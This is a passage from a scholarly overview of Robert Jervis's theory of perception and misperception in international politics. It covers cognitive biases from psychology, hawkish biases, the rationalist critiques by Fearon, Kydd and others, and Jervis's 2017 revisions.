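Officials can also mistake one part of a foreign government for the whole. According to Hypothesis 10, this happens because a state gets most of its information about another's policies from the other's foreign ministry. In 1918, Allied governments believed that Japan was preparing to intervene in Siberia with British and French agreement, even without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with the Japanese foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority in Japan that favored this. Japan did not send its main force until August, after Washington had proposed a joint expedition. Foreigners who relied on German diplomats to learn about Nazi policy had a similar problem, since many of those diplomats did not know Hitler's plans or did not sympathize with them. Jervis added that Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own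 ambassadors on purpose, so that they would deceive others more convincingly.

Hypothesis 11 is that leaders overestimate their own influence when another state does what they want, but usually blame the other side's motives when it does not. After the Russian Revolution, American representatives protested to the Bolsheviks about several of their actions. When the Bolsheviks changed their position, the representatives believed this was largely their doing. Chamberlain, by contrast, did not see that Hitler's behavior was partly a response to Britain's apparent weakness.

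Jervis accepted that people enjoy feeling influential, but he also gave a reason other than vanity for why they overestimate their influence. They know more about their own contribution to a decision than about the other causes. Suppose a government drops a policy for five equally important reasons, one of which is a foreign protest. The ambassador who delivered the protest has heard about only one of the other four. The protest is therefore half of the reasons the ambassador knows about, but only a fifth of the actual reasons.

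This explains the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. If people notice their own actions most, they should exaggerate their influence on bad behavior too. A study of 37 married couples by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly, published in 1979, suggests that they do. Husbands and wives estimated their own shares of various activities, and the two estimates tended to add up to more than the whole, for causing arguments as well as for doing chores. Jervis therefore needs another explanation for why leaders blame a rival's motives. One possibility, drawn from the spiral model, is that leaders who think their peaceful intentions are obvious do not notice that they have provoked anyone. Vanity would produce the same pattern, and the historical examples do not show which explanation is correct.

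Hypothesis 13 is that leaders find it hard to see that issues important to them may not be important to others. They may recognize another state as an opponent without realizing that it is "playing an entirely different game". Following the diplomat and historian George Kennan, Jervis gave the example of the Allies and the Bolsheviks in 1918. The Allies were absorbed in the war with Germany and could not understand people who cared more about something else, and the Bolsheviks did not understand the Allies either. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis showed how this error can make a threat fail, because the target may not value what the threatener expects it to value. Ignorance of the other side's concerns explains much of this error. But Jervis thought the error was greatest when people felt that their own concerns were vital, and a lack of information would not have that effect.

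### What Jervis took from the psychologists

While Jervis was working on his theory, the Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were running experiments on errors of judgment. They argued that people estimate probabilities with mental shortcuts, called heuristics, that produce predictable errors. Their best-known paper on heuristics appeared in *Science* in 1974, two years before Jervis's book. In 1979 they published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options.

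These dates make it unlikely that the 1976 book borrowed much directly from Tversky and Kahneman. Jervis could not have used prospect theory, and he had already made most of the claims that resemble their work on heuristics by 1968, before they had published anything together. Rose McDermott, in a memoir of Jervis for the National Academy of Sciences (2024), writes that in the early 1970s he was able to read through all the major journals in social psychology. The book draws mainly on that literature and on older research about perception and consistency. Jervis took up Tversky and Kahneman's work more fully in two articles in *Political Psychology*, one on representativeness in 1986 and one on loss aversion in 1992.

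### Availability and representativeness

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an experiment published in 1973, Tversky and Kahneman had people listen to lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then had to say whether a list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Jervis's point about historical analogies is similar, since a leader who easily remembers Munich will tend to overestimate how common leaders like Hitler are. The experiment is clearer evidence than any historical case because the researchers knew how many names were on the list, while nobody knows how many states are potential aggressors.

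Representativeness is the habit of judging whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. In *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. People ranked several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet between 85% and 90% of people in each of three groups ranked it higher, including a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford.

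Kahneman and Tversky later found the same error in forecasts about foreign policy. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they gave questions to 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing but less likely. The same error may contribute to perceived centralization. A detailed account of an enemy's scheme is persuasive because its parts fit together, but each added step makes the whole account less probable.

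Representativeness can also lead people to neglect base rates, the frequencies of different categories in the population. In another experiment from 1973, Tversky and Kahneman told one group that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The second group should have given much higher estimates of the chance that a given description belonged to an engineer, but the average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

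Jervis applied this research to foreign policy in his 1986 article *Representativeness in Foreign Policy Judgments*. As an invented example, suppose that one state in ten is an aggressor, that 90% of aggressors would build up their forces in a certain way, and that 30% of other states would do the same out of fear. Among 100 states, 9 aggressors and 27 others would build up this way, so a state that does so has a 25% chance of being an aggressor. An official who only asks whether the buildup looks like something an aggressor would do may feel almost certain that the state is an aggressor.

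But real officials, unlike the one in the example, have no base rate to use. To estimate one, they would have to decide which states and periods to count, and people who disagree about a rival's intentions would probably disagree about that too. The experiments also seem to conflict with the rest of Jervis's theory. They suggest that people give too little weight to what they knew before they saw the evidence, while Jervis thought leaders gave too much weight to their existing beliefs. The two claims are compatible if people hold on to a belief they have formed about a particular country but ignore statistics about countries in general. An official could then be too quick to decide that a state is an aggressor and too slow to reconsider.

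### Loss aversion

Prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, usually what they have now. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* quotes the political scientist Jack Levy's summary of a typical experiment. Offered a certain gain of 3,000 or an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, 80% of people took the certain gain. Faced with a certain loss of 3,000 or an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% preferred to gamble. Most people avoided risk when they stood to gain and accepted it when they stood to lose. Both times they chose the option with the worse average outcome, since the gambles are worth 3,200 and −3,200 on average.

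The choices were hypothetical, but the results largely held when Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the original experiments in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Many of the effects were smaller.

Loss aversion is the related finding that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) studied only 25 graduate students and estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. Jervis (1992) argued in *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* that if leaders are loss-averse, they will risk war more often from fear of loss than from hope of gain. A crisis should then be most dangerous when both governments think they are defending what they already have, which is the situation the spiral model describes. A state that has recently seized territory may soon regard it as its own, while the previous owner still regards it as a loss.

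It is hard to know what a leader counts as a loss. Christensen, in *Robert Jervis*, points out that prospect theory is general, but applying it requires detailed research into how the particular leader saw the situation. Without such research, it is too easy to explain any reckless decision afterwards by saying that the leader must have felt threatened with a loss. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), for example, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer suggested that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than expected. Five months later, Putin announced the mobilization of 300,000 reservists. That fits prospect theory, but a leader who calculated that the war needed more soldiers might have done the same.

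### Do known biases favor hawks?

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had documented and found that all of them made leaders more receptive to hawks, advisers who favor force and doubt the value of concessions. For example, about 80% of people think they are better drivers than average, and a leader with similar confidence in their army will find war more attractive.

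*Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, a blog post about their longer 2009 chapter, quotes their description of a war game that tested the effect of confidence. The players came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and were not all students. They ranked themselves against the other players before the game, then chose what to do in each of six rounds. Players who expected to do well were more likely to attack without provocation.

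Reactive devaluation, another item on the list, is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In one experiment, Jewish Israelis rated an actual Israeli peace proposal less favorably when they believed that Palestinians had written it. Jervis's defense of people who distrusted whatever the Soviets praised partly applies here, since an opponent's authorship might signal hidden disadvantages, but it applies less when people have the terms in front of them.

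Kahneman and Renshon claimed that hawks start with an advantage, not that they are always wrong, and cited the British debates before the Second World War as a case where the hawks were right. The advantage also depends on the choice a leader faces. Risk-taking to avoid a loss favors hawks when the alternative to fighting is a certain concession. But a leader who is content with the present situation would put it at risk by attacking, so loss aversion should then favor caution. Renshon was also modest about how much biases explain. In an interview with Hodder, in *Willing to War*, he said that people, rather than cognitive biases, make decisions, and he stressed the importance of values, ideology and material constraints.

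### Groups and experienced leaders

Leaders usually decide after discussion with advisers, who might correct one another's mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups do so in three large group experiments. The experiments covered reactive devaluation, risk-taking to avoid losses, and the intentionality bias, in which people are more likely to think an act was deliberate if it did more harm. As an example of the intentionality bias, Kertzer said in the Harvard Gazette that we ignore a stranger who brushes past us in the street but may suspect an attack if the same person slams into us.

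Groups were as biased as individuals. Having a hierarchy rather than deciding as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. These results are discouraging for Jervis's proposal to use devil's advocates, but they do not test it directly, because a diverse group may contain nobody whose job is to argue for the unpopular view.

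The participants in these experiments were not experienced leaders, but leaders probably have the same biases. The professional forecasters made the same kind of error as the students who read about Linda, and in the review of paired experiments described earlier, Kertzer found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between elites and the public. Lior Sheffer and colleagues tested sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and reported in 2018 that these politicians were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common decision-making errors. It is much harder to learn from a short online task how much the biases affect a decision that takes weeks and involves intelligence reports and a professional staff.

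Experience can reduce bias in some settings. The economist John List found that ordinary collectors of sports memorabilia were reluctant to exchange an item they had just received for another of similar value, as loss aversion predicts, while experienced dealers swapped almost half the time. Dealers trade constantly and soon learn whether they did well, whereas a president may face only one or two decisions about war and never learn what would have happened otherwise.

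A president's experience may matter more for managing advisers than for avoiding bias. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, compared the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when several of the same people advised two presidents with very different backgrounds in foreign policy. George H. W. Bush had been CIA director and vice president, while his son had been governor of Texas. She argued that experienced advisers cannot fully make up for an inexperienced president, who is less able to supervise them and question their plans.

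## Rationalist objections, Jervis's 2017 revisions and the theory's reception

*Perception and Misperception* became Jervis's most influential book, although his own favorite was the later *System Effects*, according to a tribute in War on the Rocks. *The Jervis Effect* (2026), edited by Immerman, Goddard and Labrosse, examines his influence in 31 chapters on subjects from nuclear strategy to intelligence failures. One chapter title credits him with "seminal contributions to rational theories of state behavior", even though his main critics came from the rationalist school.

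Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) tested some of Jervis's ideas against archival records. She compared how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s with how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on vivid information, especially from their own meetings with foreign leaders, and on whatever fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies paid more attention to military forces, which they could count. A president and his intelligence service could therefore disagree about a rival because they were looking at different evidence. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain, who thought after first meeting Hitler that he was a man of his word, but Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped him see that Soviet policy was changing.

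### Errors that change nothing

In 1982 the political scientist Arthur Stein argued that many misperceptions do not affect what happens. Some actors have a dominant strategy, an option that is best for them whatever the other side does. Such an actor may completely misjudge a rival and be surprised by the outcome, but it would have made the same choice with a correct belief. Stein's example was Franklin Roosevelt, who in 1941 wrongly expected Japan to give in to American demands. Roosevelt preferred war to a compromise, so he would have stood firm anyway.

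Misperception can matter when an actor's best choice depends on what the other side will do. Suppose a state would disarm if its rival did, but not alone. If it wrongly believes the rival will arm regardless, it will arm too, and both will miss an agreement they would have preferred. Stein thought misperception creates conflict in only a narrow range of situations. In the games he used to represent international crises, misperception neither created conflict nor turned a crisis into a war.

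This is a useful correction to any history that lists a government's mistakes and assumes they explain the war. It weakens the spiral model less, because that model's two fearful states are in a position where a false belief changes the choice. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) also pointed out that Stein had worked out when misperception matters but not how often those conditions occur. Conditions that are narrow in theory could still be common in practice.

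Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, accepted that not every error has consequences and asked which ones had mattered in the two world wars. He thought that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, there would still have been a war, but they would have fought it sooner and on better terms. He also doubted the misjudgments of intentions in July 1914 were crucial, but thought the governments might well have held back if they had known the fighting would last four years, so that "in at least one sense" misperception caused the First World War. This conclusion depends on his broad definition of misperception, which included miscalculating the consequences of a policy. Levy's definition excluded mistaken expectations about the future, so for him the belief in a short war was a different kind of error.

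### How to tell that a leader was wrong

Levy was concerned with how scholars identify misperceptions and show that they caused a war. The first difficulty is choosing a standard of accuracy. A historian can compare a leader's belief with what later turned out to be true, or ask whether the belief was reasonable given the information available. The two standards often lead to different conclusions. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, and explained that he simply "knew the Germans better" than the military officials who disagreed with him. Jervis saw no clear sign that Vansittart had better reasoning or more evidence than they did.

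Beliefs about probability are even harder to check. A leader who says a neighbor is probably aggressive has not necessarily made a mistake if the neighbor turns out to be peaceful, just as one dry day does not refute a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain. Losing a war does not prove that a leader misjudged it, either. According to figures Levy took from J. David Singer and Melvin Small, the state that started the war lost in 30% to 35% of interstate wars since 1816. Some of those states may have known the odds were poor and thought the alternatives were worse.

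If a government overestimates a neighbor's hostility and arms against it, the neighbor may become hostile, making the original belief look accurate. Levy's answer was to specify the date at which the belief is judged, since otherwise the same hostility could count either as a consequence of the error or as evidence that there had been no error. Even a clearly false belief may not have caused the war that followed, because a severe crisis can itself lead leaders both to exaggerate the enemy's hostility and to decide to strike first.

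Jervis agreed with much of this and applied it to his own theory. He wrote that growing hostility between two states does not show that the spiral model explains it, because the hostility may simply reveal a conflict that existed from the start. During the 1930s Japan and the United States exchanged increasingly severe threats, and each misread the other. But Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its domination of China, and the United States preferred fighting to letting Japan succeed, so more accurate perceptions would not have removed the conflict.

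Sometimes private documents do settle the matter. The historian Robert Seton-Watson studied the Eastern crisis of the late 1870s, when Disraeli's government feared Russian expansion. After reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London, Seton-Watson thought even the most anti-Russian member of the British cabinet would have found them reassuring. However, if the Russians had known the British were reading the telegrams, they could have used them to deceive the British, who would have had less reason to believe what they read.

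### Wars between leaders who reason correctly

The most influential rationalist account came from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because wars are costly, he reasoned, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. As an invented example, suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would cost each side 10. A can expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as a war would, so the puzzle is why they would ever fight.

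Suppose that B has a secret weapon that cuts A's chance of victory to 30%. B now expects 60 from a war, while A still expects 50. No division of 100 can give both sides what they expect from war. B could announce that it is stronger than it looks, but it would say the same if it were bluffing, and demonstrating the weapon might help A find a defense against it. So A has good reason to doubt B, and they fight even though both have reasoned correctly.

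A's belief about B's strength is still a misperception in the sense used here, because it is false. Fearon's account therefore explains how some misperceptions arise and why talking does not remove them. He and Jervis disagreed about what happens when two people have the same information. Fearon held that truly rational leaders would then agree on the likely outcome of a war, so any disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other does not. He recognized that people may also disagree because the world is complicated and their reasoning is limited, but he placed such cases outside a strictly rationalist explanation. Jervis considered them the normal case. Churchill and Chamberlain watched the same German actions and drew opposite conclusions, and secret information was not the main reason.

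Fearon's other main mechanism can lead to war even when nobody is mistaken. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future power, but nobody can hold it to the promise, so its declining rival may attack while it still can. Jervis had allowed for such wars. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at 50 percent and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan went to war anyway because its military position was getting worse and victory would increase its influence over its neighbors.

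Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since states can be uncertain about one another and have reasons to bluff without going to war. In Gartzke's view, Fearon's theory cannot predict which disputes will end in fighting, and explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The same difficulty applies to Jervis's theory, since governments misread each other constantly but rarely fight.

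### Rational spirals and what misperception adds

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd argued that spirals can occur without any of the psychological errors Jervis described. A state that sees its neighbor arm should become somewhat more suspicious, because aggressors arm too. If it arms in response, the neighbor has the same reason to become more suspicious. Kydd built formal models of this process in a 1997 article and in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

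An example with invented numbers shows how much is left for misperception to explain. An observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is aggressive and then sees it arm. If aggressors arm 90% of the time and fearful states 60% of the time, then among 100 such rivals, 27 would be aggressors that arm and 42 would be fearful states that arm. The chance that this rival is an aggressor is therefore 27 out of 69, or 39%.

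A second observer starts from the same 30% but wrongly believes that fearful states arm only 10% of the time. This observer expects 7 fearful states to arm, and so puts the chance of aggression at 27 out of 34, or 79%. Both observers have used Bayesian updating correctly, revising their belief according to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false. Their estimates differ by 40 points only because the second observer is wrong about how often fearful states arm.

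American officials made a similar mistake in Korea in 1950. Jervis recounts that Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China would not intervene to defend itself as American troops approached its border, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders could explain it only as unremitting hostility. They had assumed that a fearful China would stay out, so its entry seemed to prove that it was not acting from fear.

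The two observers' beliefs also tend to move in different directions over time. If the rival really is fearful, it arms 60% of the time. When it does not arm, the first observer's suspicion falls to about 10% and the second's to about 5%. On average across both outcomes, arming and not arming, the first observer's suspicion falls from 30% to 27%, while the second's rises to 49%. A rational observer's suspicion can still grow in an unlucky case, but on average it moves toward the truth. Kydd similarly concluded in his book that rational states are more likely to end up with correct beliefs about each other than with false ones. If so, a long spiral between two peaceful states is hard to explain without some misperception.

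Stein's argument implies that the stakes determine whether the second observer's error changes policy. In the earlier example about the Soviet Union, firmness was the better choice once the chance of aggression passed 20%. Both observers' estimates are above that level, so both would choose firmness and the error would make no difference. If a needless spiral were as harmful as appeasing an aggressor, the threshold would be 50%, and the first observer would conciliate while the second would threaten.

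Kydd also emphasized a way out of rational mistrust. A state can send a costly signal, a concession so great that an aggressor would be unwilling to make it. Gorbachev did this in December 1988 when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, and Western suspicion declined. But such concessions reassure only if the other side takes them as signals, and earlier Soviet ones had much less effect. When Khrushchev reduced his army in the mid-1950s, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, attributed this to Soviet weakness. Jervis noted that American officials also drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's signature of the 1955 treaty that restored Austria's independence, or from its withdrawal of troops from Finland. He suggested that people notice threats more readily than cooperation because threats are more dramatic.

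Glaser's other criticism, in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), was that Jervis had overlooked states that are both greedy (wanting to expand for reasons other than safety) and insecure. The rival in the deterrence model is greedy but feels secure, while the rival in the spiral model is insecure but not greedy. Concessions may encourage a state that is both, and threats may frighten it into further expansion, so neither model's usual advice is safe. Glaser also proposed that a country can exaggerate its insecurity because its institutions evaluate policy badly, even if its leaders have no particular psychological bias. If so, reassuring those leaders may be less useful than strengthening the people in their country who question the military's claims.

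### What Jervis revised in 2017

The second edition of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis 2017) opens with a new preface of nearly eighty pages. Jervis thought his original claims still stood, but he acknowledged that the book had offered no unified theory of perception. In a lecture the year before, according to CEU's *Perception and Misperception 40 Years Later* (2016), he said that researchers knew more than they had in 1976 but still had no such theory. One may be hard to develop. Little, a political scientist who works on formal models of belief, points out that there is only one way to apply Bayes's rule to a given set of inputs but infinitely many ways to depart from it. Experiments have found many of these departures, including opposite ones, such as giving too little weight to new information and too little to prior information.

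Jervis now said that if he had to choose the strongest influences on perception, he would choose expectations and needs. The needs could be political, such as keeping a coalition together, or psychological, such as thinking well of oneself. Giving needs this much weight was a considerable change. In 1968 he had given motivated bias a small role, and his 1976 book, despite a chapter on desires and fears, concentrated on errors of thinking. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis explained that he had relied on a decade of psychological research that had "banished emotions from human thought", and that he should have realized at the time how blinkered this was. He also reinterpreted the pattern he had found among the Finns in 1939, whose beliefs spared them a choice between two terrible outcomes. He had tried to explain the avoidance of such trade-offs by thinking alone, but he came to believe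 that people avoid them because they are painful.

His main recent example was the American invasion of Iraq. Jervis thought that in the months before the war, Bush administration officials avoided facing the likelihood of a long and expensive occupation. They felt gravely threatened by Iraq, he believed, and acknowledging that likelihood would have forced them to confront how difficult their chosen response would be, so they adjusted their estimate to suit the policy. This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from simpler ones. Officials who expected Iraqis to welcome them would have made the same forecast without any emotional need to do so, and officials who privately had doubts might have hidden them to win support.

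More researchers now study emotion directly. In his introduction to a roundtable on Robin Markwica's *Emotional Choices* (*Roundtable 10-28*), Jervis (2019) called the book the latest and most thorough contribution to this growing field. Markwica examined how fear, anger, hope, pride and humiliation affected Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis and Saddam Hussein before the Gulf War of 1991.

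In the preface, Jervis also conceded that scholars of misperception mostly study wars and intelligence disasters, so they know little about how accurately leaders perceive each other when things go well. Even if leaders badly misread their rivals in eight out of ten wars, this would be weak evidence that misperception causes war if they did so just as often in disputes that ended peacefully. Jervis had suspected in 1988 that good relations depend more often on routine and on tight limits on behavior than on accurate perception. If he was right, correcting a misperception may do less for peace than the case studies suggest.

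Jervis gave less ground to the rationalists. Bayes's rule specifies how to revise a belief once people know what the evidence is and how well it fits each explanation, but he argued that existing beliefs affect those judgments too. For example, one analyst might think there is an 80% chance that a country is hiding weapons, while another thinks the chance is 20%. Inspectors visit a site and find nothing, a result that a neutral person in this example would consider uninformative. The first analyst thinks this result is twice as likely if the country is hiding weapons, because it shows how good the country is at concealment. The second thinks it is twice as likely if there are none. After two such inspections, the first analyst's estimate has risen to 94% and the second's has fallen to 6%. Both have followed Bayes's rule, but they cannot use it to determine which of them has read the inspections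 correctly.

He also objected to the common argument that mental shortcuts are rational because thinking takes time and effort. A busy president cannot investigate everything. But unless someone separately measures the time and effort that further thought would take, the argument can justify any shortcut, because its proponents can always say that thinking harder was not worth it. In some cases, such as the vague warning to Hawaii in 1941, more thought would plainly have taken little time or effort.

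### Rational states and badly informed leaders

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato took the rationalist case further in *How States Think* (2023), which argues that states are usually rational. By their definition, a policy is rational if leaders base it on a credible theory of how international politics works and choose it after real deliberation, regardless of the results. They count Germany's decision for war in 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as rational, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an exception.

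This conflicts with Jervis less than it first appears, because a state can meet both conditions and still be wrong about its rival. Japan's leaders deliberated at length in 1941 but wrongly expected the Americans to keep the war limited and accept defeat in it. Critics have concentrated on the definition, since much depends on which theories count as credible, and Mearsheimer and Rosato decide that themselves. Yarhi-Milo, who reviewed the book in *Foreign Affairs*, objected that it neglects what psychologists have learned about individual leaders. The experiments described earlier, in which groups were as biased as individuals, also give reason to doubt Mearsheimer and Rosato's confidence in deliberation.

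Other recent work traces miscalculation to the way governments handle information. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Jost combined a cross-national data set with case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. He argues that leaders often start conflicts that end badly because they do not bring together what their officials know or could easily find out. Leaders get better information when the relevant agencies all take part in decisions and share what they have. But well-informed, well-connected agencies are also better able to punish a leader politically, so some leaders deliberately keep them apart and accept worse advice. Jost's view is less hopeful about reform than Jervis's safeguards, which assumed that leaders would want to perceive accurately if they knew how.

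One of Jost's examples is Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, who set up military outposts in territory that India disputed with China. The policy went ahead despite his defense advisers' fears, and in October 1962 China attacked and won. Poor use of advice may explain why Nehru took the risk, but it does not explain why India, as Jervis noticed, then saw the attack as unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation with China was impossible. India had understood in 1950 why American troops near the Chinese border would alarm Beijing, but it did not see its own outposts the same way.
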